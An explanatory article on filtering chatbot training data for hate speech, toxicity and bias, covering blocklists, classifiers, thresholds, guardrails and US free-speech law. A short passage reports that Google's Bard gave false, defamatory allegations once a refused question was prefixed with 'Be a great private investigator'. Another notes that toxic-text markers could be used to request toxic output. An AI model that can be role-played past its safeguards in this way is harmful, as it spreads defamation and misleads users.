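# Filtering chatbot training data for bias, offensive content and hate speech, and the free-speech objections

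## What does filtering a chatbot's training data mean, and what is the dispute?

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next likely word. The model bases its predictions on patterns in its training data, a very large body of text, most of which developers copy from the open web. That text includes slurs, hate propaganda, pornography and much one-sided opinion, and a model trained on it will reproduce some of it. Filtering means using a rule or an automatic classifier to remove texts from the training data. Curation is broader and covers every choice about what goes in, including what to seek out and how much of each kind of text to use.

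Developers have filtered training data for years without much agreement on how far to go. Supporters want chatbots that do not insult their users or repeat propaganda. Some critics object that automatic filters remove harmless writing, often about the groups the filters should protect. Others worry that a few companies decide which opinions a chatbot can express to millions of people.

### Where a developer can act

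A developer who wants a chatbot to produce less hateful or less slanted output can change its pretraining data, post-training, system prompt or guardrails.

Pretraining data is the text from which a model first learns to predict words. Most developers build it at least partly from material that overlaps with Common Crawl, a series of monthly snapshots of part of the web. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) stresses that this is not a random sample of the internet, because it favours wikis, news sites and blogs, it leans heavily towards English, and an active minority of users wrote most of it. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) explains that the useful amount of text is orders of magnitude more than people could curate by hand, so developers rely on methods that run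 over the whole collection. These range from word lists to trained classifiers. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) counts eight kinds of strategy across 55 technical papers.

After pretraining, a model simply continues whatever text it receives. It rarely declines a question, because a refusal is rarely the most likely continuation. Post-training turns it into a more useful chatbot. The developer trains the model further on example dialogues, between a few thousand and a few million, then has people rate its answers and adjusts it towards the ones they prefer. At this stage the model acquires its conversational style and learns to refuse some requests. The ratings can come from very few people. Ziems and colleagues mention one widely known set of safety ratings for which Peking University hired 28 annotators.

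Filtering happens at this stage too. *CuratorKIT* (2026) describes a toolkit for preparing post-training data, with a component that scores each example on six dimensions of toxicity. In its sample settings, the toolkit accepts an example if its highest score is below 0.1 and rejects it if that score is above 0.5. A language model can then review the examples in between.

The system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer places before every conversation, usually hidden from the user. The developer might use it to tell the chatbot to avoid slurs or to present several sides of a political question. The developer can change it in minutes without retraining the model. The prompt doesn't change what the model has learned, and it works only to the extent that the model follows it.

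The last step is a guardrail, a separate system that checks what the user types or what the chatbot is about to answer, and blocks what it classes as unsafe. Llama Guard sorts text into fourteen categories of risk drawn from Meta's own usage policy. Besides "safe" and "unsafe", Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for text whose safety depends on context or policy.

Pretraining and post-training change the model itself, while system prompts and guardrails act without changing it. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) makes much the same distinction between research methods that update a model's parameters (the numbers that encode what it has learned) and methods that act only while the model is in use.

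No single stage is enough to prevent harmful output. Henderson and colleagues point out that a model can produce harmful text even if no individual document in its training data is problematic. An older version of ChatGPT falsely stated that Lemley, one of Henderson's co-authors, had been found liable for misappropriating trade secrets. The researchers guess that the model connected his name with trade secrets because he writes scholarly articles about them. A hate-speech filter would not be expected to remove those articles. Post-training safeguards can fail too. Google's Bard declined to say what Henderson was accused of, but gave detailed, false allegations when the same question began with "Be a great private investigator".

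### A removed text and a refused answer

The earliest and latest stages of filtering can give different results for the same sentence. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran four pretraining filters and three guardrails over the same sentences from Common Crawl. One sentence, which opens "In order to further the Democrat party's gargantuan voter drive", accused the Democrats of using asylum as a cover for bringing in foreigners. None of the filters flagged it, but all three guardrails classed it as unsafe.

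A developer with this combination of tools would train a model on the sentence and then block the sentence from its conversations. The model would still have the claim and its vocabulary available, so it could in principle summarise or rebut the argument. A user who triggered the guardrail would get a refusal and so would know that something had been withheld. That user could rephrase, complain or try another chatbot, and the developer could loosen the guardrail the next day.

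If a filter had removed the sentence instead, the loss of one copy would have changed almost nothing, since the web holds plenty like it. But a filter applies the same test to everything, and if it removed most texts of this kind, the model would have little to draw on when someone asked what people with this view believe. It would probably still answer, but worse, and without a refusal the user might not realize that anything was missing. Restoring the texts would require more training, which is slow and expensive for a large model. One of the people who reviewed the sentence for Stranisci and colleagues wanted to keep it for roughly this reason, and described the harm of removal as "loss of some political points of view".

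The audit also found the opposite mismatch. A toxicity classifier built for pretraining data flagged a sentence explaining how someone examines a wart by scraping off a little rough skin, while two of the three guardrails passed it and the third marked it controversial. A developer using these tools would remove the medical explanation from the training data, even though most of the guardrails would let the chatbot give it.

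### Bias, offensive content, toxicity and hate speech

People use these words almost interchangeably, and much of the confusion in the debate starts there.

Hate speech attacks people for a trait such as race, religion or sex. Definitions vary between countries, companies and datasets, mainly over which traits count and how direct the attack must be. Offensive content is a broader and vaguer category that covers whatever many readers would find insulting, vulgar or disgusting, whether or not it has a target. In 1971, the US Supreme Court threw out the conviction of a man who had worn a jacket with an obscenity about the military draft in a courthouse corridor. The jacket offended many people but attacked no group. Hate speech can also be polite, and an essay calmly arguing that one race should lose the vote may contain no words that a blocklist would catch.

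In practice, engineers use "toxicity" to mean a score from a classifier that estimates how likely people are to judge a text rude, abusive or hateful. The score depends on the judgements of whoever labelled the classifier's training examples, and people differ. Stranisci and colleagues asked two linguistics students whether they would remove each of 500 sentences, and the students agreed on 85% of them. Since two people who mostly answer "keep" will often agree by chance, the researchers also computed Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is the agreement expected from chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They got 0.46. The researchers had picked many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed, so people would probably disagree less about ordinary web text.

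Bias, by contrast, is a systematic slant, in a body of text or in a model's answers, for or against a group or a political view. Ziems and colleagues divide the harms it can cause into representational harms (stereotyping or demeaning portrayals), allocational harms (unequal shares of opportunities and resources), and quality-of-service harms (worse performance for some users than for others).

Removing a document removes any slur in it, but a bias can come from a collection in which no single document is biased. Imagine 1,000 news articles that mention a religious minority, all accurate and civil, of which 250 concern terrorism. A toxicity classifier would find nothing to remove, yet a model trained on the articles would still associate the minority with terrorism because a quarter of them concern it. Henderson and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, linked "Muslim"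 with "terrorist" in nearly a quarter of outputs. The web also contains much open hatred of Muslims, so proportions may not be the whole explanation, but filtering out that hatred would not have removed the part of the association that came from proportions.

Language is a starker example. According to Ziems and colleagues, one large multilingual collection contains 2.7 trillion tokens (words or word fragments) of English and 600,000 of Javanese. Deleting offensive Javanese pages would not help a Javanese speaker who wants a competent chatbot.

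Developers therefore remove text to reduce hate speech, but to reduce bias they may have to add text or change how heavily each source counts. They must first decide what the right proportions would be, which is much more contestable than whether a page contains a slur. The two aims can also conflict. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that filters which reduced harmful content also made groups vulnerable to discrimination appear less often in the data, partly because hateful pages and ordinary pages about a group share so many words.

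### Three separate questions

When somebody calls filtering "censorship", or calls a failure to filter "irresponsible", the complaint could belong to any of three arguments.

Whether a developer should filter training data is a question about engineering and ethics. The answer depends on whether filtering makes chatbots less hateful, what knowledge or skill the model loses, and whether post-training or a guardrail could achieve the same result with fewer drawbacks.

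*Does filtering restrict free expression?* This question concerns the value of open discussion, whoever threatens it. If developers leave an author's page out of a training set, the author can still publish it and anyone can still read it, which is a strong reason to doubt that anybody has been silenced. But if people increasingly learn about the world through a few chatbots, views missing from the data may reach fewer people, and that could matter even though no one broke a law.

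*May a government require filtering, or forbid it?* That is a question of law, and in the United States mostly of constitutional law.

Answering one of these questions settles very little about the others. A person can consistently think that a developer is right to leave out neo-Nazi forums and that a law requiring the omission would be unconstitutional. It is also consistent to think that filtering impoverishes public debate but that a company has every right to do it. People overlook both positions when they argue about "free speech" in general.

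### Whom the First Amendment binds

A private company that filters its own training data does not violate the First Amendment, however much or little it removes and whatever its political motives. According to Freedom Forum's *Introduction to the state action doctrine* (2026), the amendment applies only when the government acts, not to private companies, private universities or individuals. Its text begins "Congress shall make no law", and courts have extended the rule to the rest of the federal government and to the states, but no further. The U.S. Supreme Court wrote in *Manhattan Cmty. Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019) that the Free Speech Clause "constrains governmental actors and protects private actors".

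The exceptions are narrow. *First Amendment Leading Case* (2019), a *Harvard Law Review* commentary on *Halleck*, lists three ways a private body can come under the Constitution: the state compels the act in question, the state is closely entwined in carrying out the body's functions, or the state has given it a public function. *Halleck* concerned a private corporation that ran New York's public access television channels and had barred two film-makers from using them. The Court held that even running these channels did not make the corporation a state actor bound by the First Amendment.

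Government compulsion is the exception most likely to matter for chatbots, because officials can pressure a company without passing a law. The Congressional Research Service's *Online Content Moderation and Government Coercion* (2022) describes how courts distinguish persuasion, which officials may use, from coercion, which can lead courts to treat a company's decision as the government's. Donald Trump's suit against Twitter over his ban failed on this point in 2022 because the trial judge found only "ambiguous and open-ended statements" by members of Congress, rather than the concrete action or threats involved in earlier cases.

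When a government does act, much depends on two legal concepts. Strict scrutiny is the most demanding constitutional test, and it requires the government to prove that its restriction on speech is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. Viewpoint discrimination means treating speech differently because of the opinion it expresses, and courts almost never allow governments to do it. The U.S. Supreme Court restated both rules in March 2026 in *Chiles v. Salazar*, which concerned a Colorado ban on conversion therapy as applied to a counsellor who only talks with her clients. The opinion lists fraud, defamation and "fighting words" (roughly, face-to-face insults likely to start a fight) among the few traditional categories in which the government may regulate content without automatically facing strict scrutiny. US law has no such category for hate speech, so an American government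 could not punish anyone for publishing most of what a hate-speech filter removes.

How this applies to language models remains open. In Brookings' *Constitutional constraints on regulating artificial intelligence*, a discussion among specialists, one speaker called the matter a grey area and another called it undecided. The first speaker also said that the First Amendment applies to humans, not to the technology, and that people make choices at several layers of a generative AI system. Assembling the dataset is one of those layers.

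## How are hateful, offensive and biased texts found and removed?

Developers turn a crawl of the web into pretraining data by discarding most of it, usually for reasons unrelated to offensive content. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, started with 252.6 billion web documents for its open model Olmo 3. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), simple rules about web addresses, length, repetition, spam and language reduced these to 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. Filters against hateful or sexual text are a few steps in a long sequence like this one. Fast steps usually come first. *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a small German-language model for phones, explains that slower steps then have less text to process.

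### Web-address blocklists

The check that needs the least computation uses only a page's address. If the site is on a blocklist, the developer discards the page without analysing its text. Developers often use UT1, a French collection of blocklists sorted by theme. Schools usually use it to control internet access, according to *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022), and its maintainer, Fabrice Prigent, updates it two or three times a week. The developers of the German model still used it in 2026 to exclude adult sites, malware and fake news, among other things.

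These blocklists contain far more pornography sites than hate sites. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes the list of about 4.6 million sites used to filter RefinedWeb, the web dataset behind the Falcon models. Of these, 4,516,478 were adult sites and only 390 came under hate and racism. Blocklists also exclude whole sites, so they can remove a neo-Nazi forum but can't remove hateful comments under an ordinary newspaper article without excluding the whole newspaper.

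A blocklist can also remove many acceptable pages. When the RefinedWeb team tested the list on 832 million pages, it matched 6.04 million. Fewer than 100 sites were on the list by mistake, but they accounted for a significant share of the matches because they included popular blogging platforms and pop-culture news sites with thousands of pages each. The team found them by inspecting every entry that matched more than 4,000 times.

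The team also scored the words in each web address. A single unambiguous word blocked a page, but milder words such as "sex" or "webcam" blocked it only if at least two appeared. This helped to keep medical and legal pages.

### Word lists

Word-list filters check the text itself. The best-known example is the filter used for C4, a dataset that Google researchers built from Common Crawl. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) reports that they removed any page containing any word on a public list of "dirty, naughty, obscene or otherwise bad words". A single occurrence was enough, regardless of how long the page was or why the word was used.

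The word list used to filter C4 was originally compiled to keep words such as "sex" out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. Excluding every page that contains such a word harms a training set far more than leaving the word out of suggestions harms a search engine. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) sorts 100,000 of the excluded documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others were about science, medicine, law and politics.

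Word lists also miss a lot, because people can express contempt in ordinary words. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) checked the finished C4 with a different word list, which marked 0.01% of documents as toxic, and with a trained classifier, which marked 5.75%. The higher figure probably overstates the problem, since a document counted as toxic if the classifier flagged even one of its sentences. But one word list is a poor test of another, and the gap suggests that C4 still held plenty of offensive text without the obvious vocabulary.

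The choice of list also determines which kind of offensive text a developer removes. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran two lists over the same web text. The matches from C4's list were mostly sexual ("sex", "porn", "nude"). Those from HateBase, a list of slurs, included "slave" and "blacks", but also "married to".

Developers sometimes use a word list that they know is too broad. The list for a Dutch model, printed in *Fietje* (2024), includes "zak", which is an insult but also means "bag". The developer accepted losing some harmless text because he was further training an existing model and preferred to cover as many bad words as possible. He planned to add other methods later, such as automatic classification.

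### Toxicity classifiers

A toxicity classifier learns from examples instead of following a fixed list. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024) describes a typical procedure. The developers took 320,000 examples from two public datasets of online comments that people had labelled for toxicity, and trained a language model on them to score any text between 0 and 1. They wanted the scores to resemble those of Perspective API, a widely used toxicity-scoring service, and checked this on 50,000 documents from Common Crawl. A developer then picks a threshold and removes any text that scores above it.

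A toxicity classifier can flag an insult that contains no word on a blocklist, and can pass a harmless sentence that contains one. But classifiers can differ widely in what they flag as toxic. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran three of them over the same sentences. Perspective API flagged 459, profanity-check flagged 2,155, and a third classifier, which Ai2 had used, flagged 2,649. Profanity-check also flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that Ai2's classifier flagged. Two developers who both truthfully report that they "filtered for toxicity" could therefore have removed largely different texts.

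How much text a filter removes also matters. Ai2's method, described in *Dolma* (2024), removes individual sentences, so a history article that quotes one racist sentence would lose only the quotation. *Efficient Models for the Detection of Hate, Abuse and Profanity* (2024) proposes scoring every sentence but discarding a document only if a certain percentage of its sentences score too high, which would leave the article intact. C4's rule would remove the whole article if the quotation contained a listed word.

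### Choosing a threshold

Hateful documents are rare, so even an accurate filter can remove more harmless documents than hateful ones. Suppose that 1% of 1,000,000 documents are hateful, and that a filter catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 2% of the rest. It removes 9,000 of the 10,000 hateful documents and 19,800 of the 990,000 harmless ones. Only about 31% of the removals are correct, and 1,000 hateful documents remain.

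The 31% is the filter's precision, the share of removals that are correct. The 90% is its recall, the share of hateful documents it catches. Moving the threshold improves one and worsens the other. In the table, the middle row is the filter above. The other two rows, whose rates are also invented, show a high threshold that catches 70% of hateful documents and wrongly flags 0.3% of other documents, and a low threshold that catches 97% and wrongly flags 8%.

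| Threshold | Hateful removed | Harmless removed | Precision | Hateful left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 7,000 | 2,970 | 70% | 3,000 |
| Middle | 9,000 | 19,800 | 31% | 1,000 |
| Low | 9,700 | 79,200 | 11% | 300 |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle removes about eight harmless documents for each additional hateful one. Lowering it from middle to low removes about 85, because the last few hateful documents look the most like harmless ones.

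Precision falls if fewer than 1% of documents are hateful. At 0.2%, the middle filter would remove 1,800 hateful documents and 19,960 harmless ones, a precision of 8%.

A filter with low precision can still be useful. The middle filter cuts the hateful share of the data from 1% to about 0.1% and loses only 2% of the harmless documents. That loss matters because a filter's mistakes cluster around particular subjects and groups. A developer with plenty of text would hardly notice losing a random 2%.

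Real precision is hard to measure, partly because people disagree about what should be removed. The two students in the audit by Stranisci and colleagues would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that the pretraining filters flagged. This implies a precision of about 11%, but the sample contained a large share of disputed sentences, so the filters would probably do better on ordinary text.

At a threshold of 0.4, Ai2's classifiers for hate and sexual content removed between 5.5% and 7.3% of the text. At 0.0004, they removed between 29.1% and 34.9%. Small test models trained on the more heavily filtered text generally did better on standard tests of language ability. Ai2 still chose 0.4, because its other filters had removed mostly different text and the stricter setting would have left too little to train on. It planned to start with more web text next time and filter it more strictly.

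### "Quality" filters

Many developers also use a classifier to select well-written pages. They train it to distinguish a trusted collection, such as Wikipedia, from random web pages, and then discard pages that are too unlike the trusted collection. One might expect this to remove hateful text as well as badly written text.

Quality filters mostly don't remove harmful text. Stranisci and Hardmeier built two and tested how often they removed sentences that word lists or toxicity classifiers had flagged as harmful. The filter trained on Wikipedia removed 15% of all sentences but less than 10% of the harmful ones. The filter trained on pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted removed 45% of all sentences but about 31% of the harmful ones. Harmful text therefore made up a larger share of the data after either filter was applied.

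Quality filters remove a lot of shopping pages and boilerplate, which are rarely hateful. An article with full sentences and a clear argument may pass them no matter what it argues for.

### Language models as judges

All of these methods have trouble telling hateful texts from texts about hate. A page that promotes a massacre and a page that documents it may share most of their vocabulary. Developers can explain the difference in instructions to a large language model, so they have begun to use such models to judge texts.

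In *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025), Mendu, Yenala and colleagues prompted OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort web pages into three classes. "Toxic" pages promote harm, "topical" pages discuss it neutrally or critically, and "safe" pages have nothing to do with it. An encyclopedia article about riots, for example, is topical, and a developer would keep it. The researchers tested GPT-4o on 491 pages that two experts had labelled. Across all kinds of toxic pages, its precision was 0.87 and its recall was 0.79. Perspective API had a similar precision, 0.80, but a recall of only 0.51.

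The judge did worse on hate and violence, with a precision of 0.73 and a recall of 0.61. The researchers blame pages that merely report what a hateful person said, so the judge was still weak here at the distinction that was supposed to be its advantage. The prompt also worked poorly with other models. Gemma 2, a smaller open model from Google, found only 23% of the toxic pages with it. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones would probably do better.

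Running a large model over trillions of words is also very expensive. Mendu and colleagues therefore used the judge to label web pages, and trained a much smaller classifier on about 253,000 of them. The classifier inherited the judge's tendency to flag pages that reported on hate, which made up most of its false positives.

With the large judge, they then compared a million pages each from raw Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb, a more recent filtered dataset. Toxic sexual pages fell from 2.2% in the raw crawl to 0.5% in C4 and 0.9% in FineWeb. Toxic pages about hate and violence did not fall, making up 0.2% of the raw crawl and 0.3% of both filtered datasets. The judge misses many hateful pages, so the true levels are uncertain, and differences this small may not mean much. But the pattern fits what is on the lists, and standard filtering has mainly removed pornography.

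### Removing single words

A document can be harmless apart from one paragraph, and deleting the whole document wastes good text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested two ways to filter individual tokens instead. *Removal* replaces each unwanted token with a blank marker. *Loss masking* keeps the unwanted token as context for later words, but the model is not trained to predict it.

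The researchers targeted medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge that small models can't acquire. To identify medical tokens, they used a tool that breaks down a larger model's internal activity into recognisable features, marked the tokens that strongly activated medical features, and trained a small classifier on these labels. The classifier reads the text on both sides of a token, because a word like "virus" may refer to medicine or computing.

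Removing tokens worked much better than removing documents. With token filtering, the largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, was as weak on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, it was as weak as one trained with about one-thirtieth. When both methods reduced medical knowledge equally, token filtering also did less damage to the model's knowledge of biology. Rathi and Radford found that even a poor classifier could be useful if its threshold was set to remove a lot of text and the model was large enough to learn what it needed from the rest, although the model still lost some general ability.

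Rathi and Radford did not test hate speech, so it's unclear how far this carries over to it. Medicine has its own vocabulary, so deleting a word like "catheter" removes specifically medical content, but a hateful sentence like "They should go back where they came from" contains no word that a developer could sensibly delete. Rathi and Radford also note that, unlike with medicine, a model trained without toxic text has still seen the words that toxic text uses in other contexts.

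### Alternatives to deletion

Deletion is the extreme case of a more general choice, which is how much each piece of text should count. During training, a model gives some probability *p* to the token that actually comes next, and training adjusts the model to make the following total as small as possible:

loss = − Σ *w* · log *p*

The sum runs over all tokens, and *w* is the weight of each one. Normally every *w* is 1, so training pushes every *p* up. Deleting or masking a token sets its weight to 0. A weight between 0 and 1 makes the model learn less from a text. Including a document twice has roughly the same effect as giving its tokens a weight of 2.

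A token's weight can also be negative, so that training lowers the token's probability. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) used negative weights to discourage toxic language. They first tried deleting the 10% of training examples that they estimated contributed most to toxic outputs, but retraining a small model on the rest reduced toxicity by 10% at best. They then scored each token by its contribution to toxic outputs minus its contribution to harmless ones, so that common words like "the" would not score highly. They gave a weight of −1 to at most 2% of all tokens, including immediate neighbours of the highest-scoring ones. This reduced toxicity much more than deletion had. The method needs toxic text in the training data, because a model cannot learn to avoid words in contexts that are missing from that data.

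Developers can also keep toxic text and label it. They put a special marker in front of each toxic passage, and the model learns that such language follows the marker. When the model is in use, they leave the marker out or use a different one that stands for clean text. The model can then still recognise hate speech, which a model trained without any might do badly. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) lists such annotation among the established strategies for pretraining, alongside adding examples of safe behaviour. However, anyone who can insert the toxic marker can use it to request toxic text. This risk matters most for models that people can download and run themselves.

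Developers can also rewrite a text to remove the abuse but keep the content. *A Survey on Efficient Large Language Model Training* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes rewriting and correcting harmful content as ways to improve post-training data, where datasets are small enough to make this practical. Rewriting suits a rude but useful answer on a programming forum, but not a historical speech, because the model would learn a polite version instead of what the speaker said.

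Finally, developers can add kinds of text that are underrepresented in the data. They can look for more of it or generate it with another model, which is cheaper but adds that model's biases. For BLOOM, an open multilingual model, language researchers held hackathons to list sites worth including. This let people with relevant knowledge choose what went in, instead of letting a web crawl determine the proportions.

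### Why deletion does little against bias

Bias mostly has to be handled with these alternatives, because it often lies in proportions across many acceptable documents. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* tested a question-answering model trained on C4 with thousands of questions about two people of different ethnicities. The model had to say which of the two fitted a description, such as being bad at driving, with no evidence either way. It tended to choose "Jewish" for favourable descriptions and "Arab" for unfavourable ones. The paper then counted positive and negative words in C4 paragraphs that mentioned either group, and found that 73.2% of these words were positive near "Jewish", compared with 65.7% near "Arab".

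A developer could try to close that gap by deleting text. About 412,000 of the roughly 1.2 million positive or negative words near "Arab" were negative. To reach 73.2%, the developer would have to delete about 123,000 of the negative words, or 30%, together with the text around them. Some of that text is surely hateful, but much of it could be accurate reporting about wars, and the developer couldn't tell from any one article whether it belonged to the 30%. The developer could also reach 73.2% without deleting anything, by adding text with about 336,000 positive words.

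Developers could also choose less biased sources. The gap was 4.5 percentage points in *New York Times* articles, instead of 7.5, and there was none in Al Jazeera articles. But a source that treats these two groups evenly may be biased about others, and the researchers thought it would be very hard to control many biases at once by choosing sites. They also had not shown that the word counts caused the model's answers, so some bias might remain even if the counts were perfectly balanced.

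Some biases don't involve positive or negative language. Meta counted pronouns in the training data for its Llama 2 model. Among documents with third-person pronouns, about 51% contained "he" or its forms and about 28% contained "she" or its forms (*Llama 2*, 2023). This imbalance is in the collection as a whole, so a filter that judges each document separately can't detect it.

### What developers say they do

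Some developers publish their full filtering method, while others publish nothing about it. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed technical reports and found that those for Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma and Ai2's Dolma dataset described toxicity classifiers, and those for C4, Falcon and Gemma described rules such as word lists. Some reports only refer to a policy. Google's Gemini team, for instance, wrote that it removed harmful content "based on our policies". The survey found no mention of filtering harmful pretraining text in the reports for Anthropic's Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and xAI's Grok-2.

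Developers that don't mention a filter may still use one. Rathi and Radford write that most leading laboratories use basic data filtering as part of their safety work, and cite documents from OpenAI, Google and Meta, some as recent as 2025. But this leaves out details that outsiders would need to judge the filters, such as the categories, the thresholds and the amount removed. Stranisci and Hardmeier saw developers becoming less open about filtering. Developers had previously documented their filters and sometimes released both filtered and unfiltered data, but recent reports had become generic. They also thought that developers had lost interest in filtering pretraining data for harm and were relying on post-training instead.

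For the Dolma dataset in 2024, Ai2 removed sentences that its hate classifier flagged. The steps it lists for Olmo 3's web text in 2025 include a blocklist for spam and adult sites, but no toxicity classifier. Ai2 now puts more effort into choosing how much of each kind of text to use. It sorts documents into 24 topics, including politics and adult content, and divides each topic into 20 levels of quality, so it can set the amount used from each of the 480 groups. The examples of good text used to train its quality classifier came partly from conversations with chatbots and from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply.

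Other developers left toxic text in on purpose. The RefinedWeb team refused to use classifiers on the content of pages because earlier research had found that they removed too much text from minorities. In 2023, Meta also decided not to remove toxic data from the pretraining set for Llama 2, where a classifier rated about 0.2% of the documents as more likely toxic than not. Meta argued that a model which had seen such text could do more tasks well, including detecting hate speech, and that filtering less reduced the risk of accidentally removing some demographic groups from the data. It had also observed that models trained on less heavily filtered data needed fewer examples in post-training to become reasonably safe. Meta acknowledged that anyone deploying the base model, before post-training, should add further safeguards. For Llama 3, according to Stranisci and Hardmeier, Meta detected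 toxic text without removing it and used the information later in development.

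## What is the case for filtering?

Meta kept toxic text in Llama 2's pretraining data because it expected the text to be useful. Supporters of filtering have to show that such text does harm and that removing it before training is a sensible way to prevent that harm. Most of their four main arguments are reasons to prevent hateful output, which a developer could also attempt with post-training or a guardrail, so those arguments don't by themselves justify filtering in particular.

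### Models reproduce what they read

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) makes the best-known argument for filtering. Web text over-represents some groups of people, along with their prejudices, so a model trained on it will learn and express those prejudices, and may amplify them. People then publish what the model writes, and later models train on that too.

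"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues that text from the web overrepresents some groups of people. Young people and people in rich countries have better internet access. Harassment drives others away from the big sites, and in several documented cases Twitter suspended people who had received death threats but left up the accounts that sent them. Crawlers tend to miss blogs that few other sites link to, such as those where older people discuss ageism. Developers' choices narrow the sample further. OpenAI built the dataset for GPT-2, an early model, from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of Reddit's US users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29.

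Bender, Gebru and colleagues conclude that white supremacist, misogynistic and ageist views are more common in the training data than in the general population. Their figures don't quite establish this, because they describe who the writers are, not what they think. But the case for filtering doesn't depend on this comparison, because the data contains a fair amount of hateful text and models reproduce it.

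Mendu and colleagues tested how often models produce harmful text. They took 10,376 snippets from web pages, cut each one off where a harmful continuation seemed most likely, and had six models without post-training continue them. When the opening was harmless, the result was harmful in some way about 10% of the time, and promoted hate or violence about 1% of the time. When the opening was already harmful, the result was rated harmful 76% of the time, but this figure is inflated because the judge scored the opening and the continuation together. The snippets were also chosen because they were likely to lead to harmful text, so ordinary use would produce less of it. Still, models without safeguards sometimes produce hateful text even when the opening is harmless.

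Bender, Gebru and colleagues argue against relying on the usual filters. They object that C4's word list excludes pages with words such as "twink", which gay men use among themselves, and so removes text that describes marginalised people favourably. They want developers to choose what to include, instead of collecting everything and filtering it afterwards, and to collect only as much as they can document. Their argument therefore supports careful curation more than deletion, though few developers of large models would accept such a limit on how much they collect.

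### How much hateful text web data contains

Estimates of how much hate speech web data contains vary widely. In *What's in the Box?*, Luccioni and Viviano (2021) ran three hate-speech detectors over 5.8 million pages from a late-2020 Common Crawl snapshot. One classifier flagged 4.02% of the pages and another 5.24%. The third detector, a list of hateful words and phrases, flagged 6.38% when a page needed at least three matches, and would have flagged 17.78% if one match were enough.

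The detectors produced similar totals but found different kinds of content. The word list picked up racial slurs, one classifier also found debates about racial supremacy, and many of the pages the other classifier flagged were pornography that mentioned violence against particular ethnic groups.

Mendu and colleagues put the figure for Common Crawl at only 0.2%, using a judge that places pages that merely discuss hate in a separate category. The judge missed 39% of hateful or violent pages in testing, but correcting for that would raise the figure only to about 0.3%. Most of the gap between this and Luccioni and Viviano's figure probably comes from what the detectors count. Luccioni and Viviano's classifiers were trained on social media posts and web forums, and none of their detectors was designed to recognise a page that quotes hate to criticise it.

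The lower figure, 0.2%, is more believable, but it still amounts to about 5 million of the 2.6 billion pages in the snapshot that Luccioni and Viviano sampled.

Hate is also a small part of what Mendu and colleagues classed as toxic, which included pornography, dangerous misinformation, illegal activities and self-harm. Together, these categories made up 4.1% of Common Crawl, 2.1% of C4 and 3.9% of FineWeb. Citing "4% toxic" as the amount of hate speech in web data overstates it about twentyfold.

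The audit also shows why removal is difficult. Pages that only discuss hate or violence were much more common than pages that promote it:

| Dataset | Promotes hate or violence | Discusses it | Discussing pages per promoting page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 0.2% | 1.2% | 6 |
| C4 | 0.3% | 2.8% | 9 |
| FineWeb | 0.3% | 3.5% | 12 |

A filter that couldn't tell hateful pages from news reports, histories and similar pages would remove 6 to 12 non-hateful pages for every hateful one. The ratio is worse in the datasets already filtered for quality, partly because those filters discarded shopping sites and kept news.

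### Hateful output harms people

In *Dignity and Defamation*, his 2009 lectures, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron defends laws against hate speech, which he regards as the defamation of a whole group. By "dignity" he means a person's standing as an equal member of society. He argues that people going to work or taking their children to school need some assurance that strangers will respect this standing. In *The Harm of Hate Speech*, published in Eurozine, he writes that a hateful poster's message to its targets begins "Don't be fooled into thinking you are welcome here". He compares hate speech to a slow-acting poison, and the laws against it to environmental laws.

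Teaching slides from MIT OpenCourseWare give a three-premise argument that laws punishing hate speech are legitimate. First, assurances of justice are a public good, something everyone can enjoy without using it up, like clean air. Second, if they are a public good, laws may punish activities that undermine them. Third, public hate speech undermines them.

The case for filtering rests only on the claims that a chatbot's hateful output does this kind of harm and that the developer can prevent it without undue burden. The premise about punishment is unnecessary because filtering data punishes nobody.

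Waldron's account fits chatbots that post on social networks much better than those that answer privately. He is mainly concerned with public, lasting hate, because it changes how a society looks to the people who live in it, and a private answer on one person's phone can't do that, at least not directly. A hateful poster on a street also shows its targets that somebody nearby wants them gone, whereas a slur from a chatbot is weaker evidence of what any neighbour thinks.

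A critical review of Waldron's later book *The Harm in Hate Speech*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, suggests a simpler account that also covers private conversations. The reviewer thinks "the public good of assurance" is an oddly abstract name for what happens to people who are called parasites or animals. They suffer cruelty and humiliation, and that is bad enough. On this account, a Jewish student who asks a chatbot for help with an essay and gets an antisemitic joke is harmed even if nobody else sees it. She has a much stronger complaint than a user who spent an hour trying to provoke the joke.

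But the reviewer also asks why harm from abuse should count when other harm from speech does not. A congressman who argues for abolishing Medicare, the US health programme for older people, may endanger vulnerable people more than a racist pamphlet does. A developer who removes text because it harms vulnerable people would need a reason to keep the congressman's speeches. The obvious reason is that democracies have to argue about health spending, but a developer who gives that reason is weighing the value of speech as well as its harm.

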